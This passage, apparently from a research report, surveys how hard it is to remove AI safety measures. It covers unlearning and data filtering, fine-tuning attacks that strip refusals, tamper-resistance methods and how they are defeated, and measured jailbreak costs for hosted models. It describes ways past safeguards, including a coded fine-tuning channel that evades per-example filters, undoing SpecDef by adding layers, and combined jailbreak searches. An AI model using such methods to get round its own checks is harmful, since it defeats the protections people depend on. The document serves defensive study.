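Six of the methods look robust in the last column only because they had already failed in other ways. Three never made the model forget anything, so there was nothing to regain, and the other three ruined the model. GA (gradient ascent), for example, trains a model to predict the unwanted texts badly, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold on ordinary text.

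RMU was the most precise of the 12 methods on this model, but it still cut accuracy by 28 per cent on neighbouring subjects, such as college biology, compared with 48 per cent on the unwanted ones. After retraining, the model regained 27 percentage points. These results come from one model with one fixed amount of retraining, and the same method sometimes behaved differently on other models. They still show that resistance to relearning means little unless the tester also checks that the model had forgotten the subject and still works.

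### Leaving the material out

Because erasing knowledge from a model is so difficult, a developer can instead try to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full collection of texts and the others on versions without the documents most relevant to biological threats.

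The researchers made a list of key terms from 24,453 papers in the WMDP collection and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter deleted everything it flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a small AI model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

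Filtering this broadly removes a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the filter caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and they scored at chance level on WMDP when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

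To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge, while models with post-training safeguards recovered it more than ten times sooner. Training on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores. An attack that tampers with activations instead of weights did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the model couldn't compare the options. The researchers suspect the attack helped the models guess better.

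They also tried replacing the missing knowledge by adding texts with deliberately wrong biology. At least with this method, that worked less well than just leaving the knowledge out. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because any text that sounds like biology helps a model guess.

The 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of what the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably manage thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good texts than finding computing power. For an open-weight model, filtering therefore makes K, the circumvention cost, roughly the cost of collecting the missing material and training the model on it, which is finite but higher than the cost of reversing unlearning.

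*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

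Filtering could work less well on larger models, because they may learn more from the few dangerous passages a filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from scraps of it in its English training documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) responded to this problem by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

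Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite the worry that a model must understand a subject to recognise and decline questions about it.

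These results are encouraging for a developer who wants a model to lack a whole field of knowledge. But the models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and a trend seen up to 1.8 billion weights may not continue at larger sizes. None of the models could reason well enough to reconstruct much of the missing knowledge.

### Cheaper ways to imitate a model that never learned

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who later finds a gap in the filter would have to train the model again from scratch. Lee and colleagues found a partial way round this. They made a model unlearn a subject by an ordinary, reversible method, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate it. The new model picked up the behaviour without the knowledge still hidden in the first model, and in some tests it relearned the subject almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly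 filtered data.

Imitation from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise.

The weights don't change if α is 0, and nothing of the old model is left if α and β are both 1. At values in between, the developer partly damages the model, then repairs it by training it to imitate the undamaged version. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

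That result came from small models meant to forget Korean or arithmetic. On WMDP, with an existing model of about 2 billion weights, the method made relearning harder but lowered the general knowledge score by almost 5 per cent, and some rival methods had an overall trade-off that was at least as good. Lee and colleagues think they used too little data to repair the model, and a large developer could afford to use more.

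Shilov and colleagues instead confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. Before training, they reserve a small share of the weights in each layer. When the model trains on a text about the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on a clearly harmless text, they switch off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled texts can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

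The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. An unlabelled dangerous document still mostly changes the reserved weights, because those already handle the subject, and the developer then deletes those weights. In a model trained on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore normal performance. Overcoming the strictest data filter took just as many tokens, while overcoming RMU took only 13 million. The method required about 6 per cent more computation for training. The model had just 254 million weights, so this too is far from a demonstration at full scale.

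*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that getting two models from one training run is another benefit. A provider could give verified biologists the complete model and everyone else the version without the reserved part. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea of removable knowledge to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token.

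### What a model can work out or look up

The strongest argument for all these methods is that a model can't reveal what it never learned. This is strictly true for some information. Suppose a bank chooses a 20-digit code at random and nothing in a model's training data depends on it. Even if an attacker downloads the model and changes its weights, the chance that it produces the code in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰, whatever they type. More computing power doesn't improve those odds, just as it doesn't help break a one-time pad, so the model's lack of knowledge is an absolute restriction in this case.

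Most dangerous knowledge, though, follows to some degree from other knowledge, so a capable model can work it out. A developer could delete every example of multiplication from the training data, but a model that can add could still find 17 × 23 by adding 23 seventeens together. Likewise, a model that has never encountered sourdough but has learned about yeast, dough and ovens could probably suggest leaving flour and water in a warm place for a few days. It couldn't work out an arbitrary fact, such as which bakery won last year's local competition.

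Hacking is probably closer to a general skill than to a single fact that can be left out of the training data. If a developer removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and the model still did well on a hacking test, the filter might have missed a lot of relevant material. Or the model might have learned most of its skill from text that no developer would want to remove, such as ordinary programs, bug reports and advice on securing a network. The second problem would be more serious, because better filtering wouldn't solve it.

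A model needs to understand how a program works to find flaws in it, and the same understanding makes the model useful to programmers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how far filtering can limit abilities, such as hacking, that are closely tied to beneficial ones. It is also unknown how much harmless data a model needs before it develops a dangerous ability, or how that amount changes with the model's size.

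A model can also use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and included a summary of a relevant scientific paper in the prompt for each. The filtered models, which lacked this knowledge, then answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the summaries, but combining fine-tuning with the summaries defeated every safeguard the researchers tested.

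O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because someone who can search for the information could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who needs the model to explain a difficult paper. Their experiment can't settle the point, because they deliberately chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary. It shows that a model that lacks the knowledge can find an answer in a text it is given, but not that it can turn several specialist papers into usable instructions.

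A provider has more control over a hosted model. The provider can switch off web search for sensitive subjects, or connect the model to a specialist database only for verified users. But a user can still paste a document into the prompt, and the provider then has to rely on filters again.

Filtering training data does little to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks any better than unfiltered models. A model needs very little information to write an insult or comply with a harmful request. But the exact conditions for a difficult laboratory procedure may appear in only a few documents, which are easier to withhold.

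The claim that a model can't reveal what it never learned is therefore most reliable for precise facts that nobody can deduce, such as the result of a particular experiment, and probably least reliable for skills that combine ordinary knowledge, such as hacking. Help with a biological weapon would involve both facts and skills of these kinds. A filtered model might still be good at planning experiments and finding mistakes while lacking the measurements that only specialists have published. How much that slows an attacker depends on whether they can find those measurements elsewhere or make them in a laboratory.

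## What an attacker can undo by training the model

Developers leave a lot of dangerous knowledge in their models and rely on refusal training to keep users from getting it. An attacker who can train the model further can try to undo the refusals. A provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for a customer can inspect the training data and the resulting model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it in private.

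### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds, and training it on a handful of examples can be enough. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites research that traced refusals to a single pattern in a model's internal calculations, which helps to explain why so little training can remove them.

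In the best-known demonstration, described in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. The test set had 330 instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited. The attack needed far fewer examples than the thousands or even millions that developers had used to make their models safe.

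Training on ten other examples, none openly harmful, had much the same effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight model Llama 2. Training on popular datasets with no harmful purpose also weakened the refusals, though less. A school that fine-tuned a model as a tutor could therefore have made it less safe without meaning to.

Those models are obsolete, but refusals in newer ones are still easy to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, using 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

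The researchers counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the results would overstate the danger. When the researchers maximised harmful answers regardless of the damage to the model's abilities, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent, which made it much less capable of giving useful help. Under the condition, malicious tampering brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score to 0.85 on average, and harmless fine-tuning brought it to 0.35. In a smaller trial, the larger version of the model was no better protected. The same attack brought the 70-billion-weight version to 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version to 0.83.

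### Fine-tuning through a provider

The obvious defence is for the provider to check the examples that customers upload. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for instance, rejects a dataset if too many examples break its rules. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that no check can be sufficient if it judges each example, or each later conversation, by itself.

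A model can usually word a harmless reply in several equally natural ways. An attacker can fine-tune it to choose among them according to a private code, so that the choice of wording reveals the answer to a forbidden question. Every training example is then an ordinary request with a reply the model might have written anyway. A filter that rejected such examples would also reject the same examples from honest customers. A filter that reads one example at a time can't detect the harmful information, which is in the relation between many examples.

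The argument holds only if the provider allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it, and the model's replies vary in ways that look normal. Both conditions are realistic. A moderator who sorts threatening messages needs a model that will process them, and language models can usually phrase something in more than one way.

In a test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fine-tuned model answered 60 of 61 multiple-choice questions about explosives correctly. When two additional monitors checked every reply, a model trained with the better of two versions of the attack still answered 59 correctly. The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the training data contained no harmful text.

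This is a more practical form of the private code from Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, because the model learns the code during training and later prompts don't have to mention it. But the provider still has the training data, and a reviewer who studied all of it together might work out the code.

The attack is also slow. The model's choice among four wordings conveys only which of four answers is right. Davies and colleagues suggest that a model could spell out a longer answer letter by letter, but they didn't test this. A recipe of 1,000 letters would take 1,000 exchanges, which a provider might well notice if it reviewed the account as a whole. Davies and colleagues don't consider this the most practical attack, but it matters because it rules out one type of defence, however good the filter is.

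Providers can instead judge a whole fine-tuning job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the uploaded data and access to the model before and after training. The agent could look for patterns in the data, guess what the customer was trying to do, and test that guess on both models. Testing the models matters because some altered models behave well until someone addresses them in the right code. The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks that ordinary data screening had missed and on five legitimate jobs.

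The agent detected 56.2 per cent of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and it caught each of the eight at least some of the time. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 audits of legitimate jobs, so 1 per cent is a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same set-up detected only 6.2 per cent of the attacks, although one with fewer tools detected 45.3 per cent. Some of the alarms on legitimate jobs were reasonable, since harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A provider could probably use such an agent to select jobs for human review, but an attacker with several accounts could keep trying.

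A provider also controls the training and can add a safeguard that the customer cannot switch off. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a test in which 5 to 30 per cent of the uploaded examples were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B an average harmfulness score of 69 out of 100. The paper's method reduced the score to 6, while accuracy on the customer's own task fell by less than one percentage point. Four older defences left scores between 25 and 63. Because the test varied the share of harmful examples, it is weak evidence about attacks in which every example is harmless.

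The provider can also mix safety examples into the customer's data, test the finished model before releasing it, and filter its prompts and answers afterward. It can limit fine-tuning to customers it has vetted. None of these measures stops every attack, but an attacker has to get past them while the provider is watching, and may lose the account at any point.

### Training a model to resist tampering

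The developer of an open-weight model has to build all of the model's protection into the weights before release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known method for this, usually called TAR. Unlike ordinary refusal training, which improves the model's current behavior, TAR tries to improve how the model will behave after an attacker has trained it further.

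At each stage of training, the developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, TAR looks for weights w that minimise

average over attacks A of harm(A(w)) + λ × damage(w).

A(w) stands for the weights after attack A. The harm term is high if the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than to refuse, and the damage term is high if the model has become worse at harmless tasks before the attack. λ reflects how much the developer cares about that damage.

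*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* tested TAR against a range of attacks, called it the first robust method under the tests it considered, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance is "tractable". But a simulation can cover only some attacks, and a real attacker can use others. Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) re-examined several such safeguards and warned developers and policymakers against relying on them too heavily.

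The dispute was largely about testing. A fine-tuning attack has many settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A safeguard can hold at one setting and fail at another, so a developer who tests only a few settings may greatly overestimate its strength.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how much a safeguard's resistance can depend on the attacker's learning rate. They took a model protected with TAR that scored 29 per cent on the WMDP biology questions and retrained it on biology. At the highest learning rate, it passed 60 per cent after about 66 steps. At the lowest, it had reached only 31 per cent after 510 steps, so a test at that rate alone would make the safeguard look excellent. A model without the safeguard started at 48 per cent and needed about 10 steps to pass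 60 per cent, so TAR slowed the attacker by only a matter of minutes.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but the best last several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

TAR also makes the model less capable. Hossain and colleagues found that it lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 but cut the model's score on the general test from 45 per cent to about 18 per cent. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The researchers also applied seven defences, including their own version of TAR, to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

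Some of the defences worked against weak attacks. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences in that trial scored at least 0.82. This sort of protection could still help the school with the tutor, which doesn't want to remove the safeguards and won't search for a setting that removes them.

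An attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo and colleagues tested two simple attacks that involve no further training against TAR and SEAM. SEAM is a "self-destructing" safeguard, designed so that training a model towards harmful answers ruins its other abilities. On one set of harmful requests, the better attack raised the success rate from 2 to 73 per cent for SEAM and from 5 to 26 per cent for TAR. On another set, the rate for TAR rose from 4 to 62 per cent.

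These rates somewhat favour the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack succeeded. But ten well-chosen variants achieved 85 per cent of the full effect on average. SEAM's penalty for retraining didn't help, because the attacks didn't retrain the model and the knowledge was still in it. When Kuo and colleagues included one of these attacks in the safeguard's training, success rates fell by only 10 to 20 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

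### Blocking further training altogether

In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, their own method, SpecDef, was the strongest defence against ordinary retraining. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, and the largest step that works depends on how sharply the model's errors change when a weight changes. SpecDef makes a few parts of the model extremely sensitive to weight changes without altering the model's answers.

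Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by 6. The developer replaces it with two parts, which multiply by 6,000 and then by 0.001. The output stays the same, but a small change to the second number now has 6,000 times as much effect. The largest stable training step for that number shrinks by a factor of 6,000², or 36 million. Steps that small hardly change the model's other weights, while larger steps make its calculations unstable.

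With SpecDef at high enough settings, retraining an 8-billion-weight model wrecked it at every learning rate the researchers tried. Before retraining, the protected model scored within about one percentage point of the original on ordinary tests. Applying SpecDef to a 20-billion-weight model took less than 15 seconds. However, SpecDef blocks all further training, including by a hospital or a translator with good reasons to adapt the model, and people often choose open-weight models because they can adapt them. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims more narrowly to stop a released model from acquiring one chosen ability while keeping it useful for everything else.

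SpecDef isn't secure against an attacker who understands it. In the example, they can multiply 6,000 by 0.001 and get 6 again. A developer could try to hide the change better, but Rosati and colleagues prove that this wouldn't be enough. If M is the largest amplification anywhere in a model with n layers, an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. The attacker then has a larger model that gives the same answers and can be trained again.

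Suppose the attacker needs to bring the amplification down to 10. If the developer set M to a million, k has to be 6, because 10⁶ is a million. If M is a trillion, k has to be 12. Making M a million times larger only doubles the size of the model the attacker has to train. The effort needed for the attack grows only with the logarithm of M, so the attacker has the advantage, unlike someone trying to break a cipher with a long key.

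The proof covers safeguards that work by slowing training down, under fairly standard assumptions about how a model is built. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence would have to work in some other way, and they don't claim that no such defence exists.

### Measuring what remains when the safeguards are gone

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the resulting model could be. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and gave it web access for the biology tasks. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than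 existing open-weight models.

This evidence is more reliable than a claim that a model resists tampering, because it doesn't depend on any safeguard working. It does depend on how good OpenAI's researchers were at acting as attackers, and on the tools they had in 2025. Someone with better tools might get more out of the same weights, which OpenAI can't recall.

A developer can use the method to learn whether a model needs a restriction, but not to create one. If the altered model is dangerous, the developer has to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous knowledge before release. Such tests are also rare. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that developers of leading open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had identified only one leading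 open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker would.

Some open-weight models have hardly any refusals for an attacker to remove. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's capabilities in hacking and biology were only a few months behind those of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

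An attacker with GLM-5.2 doesn't need to fine-tune it for the kinds of task in SaferAI's test, although a model that refuses no dual-use tasks isn't necessarily flawed. GLM-5.2 also lowers K₀, the cost of the outside option, for anyone deterred by the safeguards on another model of similar ability. If a developer made its own open-weight model very hard to tamper with, doing so would protect the public only from what that model can do and GLM-5.2 can't.

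### How high the cost of tampering could go

Someone who has a model's weights can always set them aside and train a new model, so if they can get suitable data, K can't exceed the cost of training a model with the restricted ability from scratch. Tamper resistance alone therefore can't make a restriction absolute. Where even training from scratch would fail, as with the bank's 20-digit code, the restriction comes from keeping the information secret.

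A safeguard that took as much work to remove as training a new model would still be valuable. It would be complete in the sense that an attacker would gain nothing by starting from the released weights instead of training their own model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly describes the aim of the research as making removal more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

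Existing safeguards are far from the limit, which is to make undoing them cost as much as training a model from scratch. The data-filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are among the most resistant, and still lacked most of the filtered-out knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that those steps cost about $200. They used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so at the same price per word, training the model from scratch would cost around $360,000. Even this strong result shows resistance only to an attack that costs a small fraction of the limit.

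Rosati and colleagues also trained one of the filtered models to score above 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions in about 126 steps. The model started at 41 per cent and can guess some of the answers, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. At the highest learning rate, filtering still lasted longer than any of the other older methods.

The computing cost of an attack is the number of training steps multiplied by the cost of each step. Steps cost more on larger models, so the same safeguard might be more expensive to remove from a model with a trillion weights. But nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size, and it could fall if larger models learn faster. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier, since even thousands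 of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Safeguards also probably can't make adding a restricted capability to a released model as expensive as training a new model from scratch. A released model has to be useful, so it already has most of what an attacker would otherwise pay to create, including language, programming and general science. The attacker only has to add the missing part. For that to be as expensive as starting again, nothing else in the model could help it learn the restricted subject, which is hard to imagine for a model that can teach a student basic microbiology.

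If the weights themselves resist training, the attacker can use the model as a teacher, by training a new model to imitate its permitted answers. Lee and colleagues found that imitation passes on a model's behaviour without the knowledge hidden in its weights. It would probably leave tamper resistance behind for the same reason, since that too is a property of the particular weights. The attacker could then teach the new model the restricted subject in the usual way. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers with the budget to do this, or to train from scratch, from their analysis. For the attacker who can afford either,

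K = min(retrain the released model, imitate it and add what is missing, start from scratch).

Tamper resistance raises only the cost of retraining the released model. Once that exceeds the cost of imitating the model, further resistance adds no protection. Starting from scratch also costs less than developing a leading general-purpose model, because the attacker may need only one of its abilities, and this cost falls as computing gets cheaper.

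## What it costs to break the safeguards of hosted models

An attacker without access to a model's weights has to find a jailbreak. Researchers estimate K, the circumvention cost, by attacking hosted models and recording either the dollars or the hours of expert work they spend. The same model can seem much harder to break by one measure than by the other.

### The price of breaking four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, published what it costs to break the safeguards of four hosted models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceX's Grok 4.5. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

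The researchers tested these combinations on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they started with eight requests per field and dropped any combination that failed on more than half of them. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field.

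Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Fable 5 or Sol, and the expert's combinations also failed on both. On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations worked, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. An expert attacking Grok would usually succeed on the first or second try, so nearly all of the cost would be the expert's time.

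The averages of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to confirm that it works reliably. Ten variations on one idea are also less useful than ten different ideas. FAR.AI made a separate estimate that accounts for both.

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
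| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The prices depend heavily on the method. For cyberattacks with Grok, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. The table's estimate is $206, and an attacker who tested every candidate in full, without a quick check first, would pay $954. The models ranked the same however FAR.AI adjusted its calculation, so the comparison between them is much more reliable than any single price.

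These figures cover only the query fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Breaking Grok would cost a good deal more than $58 for a novice who had to build the software first.

Grading errors may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. AI graders judged the answers, and FAR.AI compared their verdicts with human ones on 600 examples. The graders rarely mistook a failure for a success, but they missed 24 per cent of the successes overall and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third at random, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. Grading errors can't be the whole reason, because the graders also missed 27 per cent of the successes in explosives, and the search still found universal jailbreaks there. Ten of the expert's combinations were also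 universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5, which suggests a real improvement.

### What a failed search shows

The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and Sol is a statistical lower bound, not a price FAR.AI measured. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked on a model, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5 per cent of the time. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 1,000 work. Anyone searching the same collection at random would then have to test more than 330 combinations on average to find one that works, and the bound is the cost of that many tests.

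The bound therefore depends on how many failed attempts the testers made before stopping. With the same safeguards, the calculation would have given about $1,400 if FAR.AI had stopped after 100 failures and about $142,000 if it had continued to 10,000. The true cost could be far higher than $14,200, or infinite if no combination in the collection works.

The cost could also be far lower for someone who searches for attacks differently. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it considers especially effective against the best-defended models, though more expensive to run. It tested only chat, not agents with tools, and didn't check whether the answers were correct.

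The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had already broken Sol's safeguards by the time the model launched on 9 July 2026, a few days before FAR.AI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI attacked the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some of them worked for long tasks carried out by agents. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

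AISI had advantages that a criminal wouldn't have. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the safety policy, the written reasoning of the AI monitor that checks answers, and live feedback from the filters. Its success shows that Sol's safeguards couldn't completely stop an expert with that access, and an outsider would probably need more hours than AISI did.

The two teams also got different results for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak, but OpenAI had updated the safeguards in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

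### The challenges to Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has protected its strongest models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers since May 2025, and it pays outsiders to attack them. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic researchers ran the attack on three protected models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). With 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past the filters 92 to 100 per cent of the time.

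Fable 5, a later model, had stronger safeguards. Before its launch in June 2026, outsiders in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's account as reported by HEAL Security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) said that nobody had yet found one, and that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

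By then people had already found narrower ways past the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same things. Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale that gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak if it offers attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide. This is in effect a comparison with K₀, the cost of the outside option. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests.

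Some outsiders make broader claims. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The government-ordered suspension of Fable 5 cut that test short, so 11 is a minimum. Franco (2026) ran an automated test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

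Anthropic disputes some of the public claims. SecurityWeek reported that the company examined one researcher's examples and found that some didn't come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable the separate filters.

These findings are easier to reconcile if safeguards are stronger on some subjects than others. A jailbreak can work on insults, scams and many other requests without working on the few subjects that Anthropic guards most heavily. Hall's count and Franco's conclusion are not evidence of a universal jailbreak in biology or cyberattacks. Nor is the failure to find one in 1,000 hours evidence that Fable 5 is hard to break on other subjects.

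### Hours of expert work

AISI's figures support that explanation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's attacks, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Times also differed between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

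AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best-known figure. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find biological misuse jailbreaks rose 40-fold, from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is real progress, but part of the rise shows that a known attack had stopped working. Davies explains that his team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes didn't include the work of discovering it.

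Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate filters, rather than to more intelligent models. In a public jailbreaking competition that AISI helped run, differences in capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A developer therefore can't expect its next model to be much harder to break just because it is more capable.

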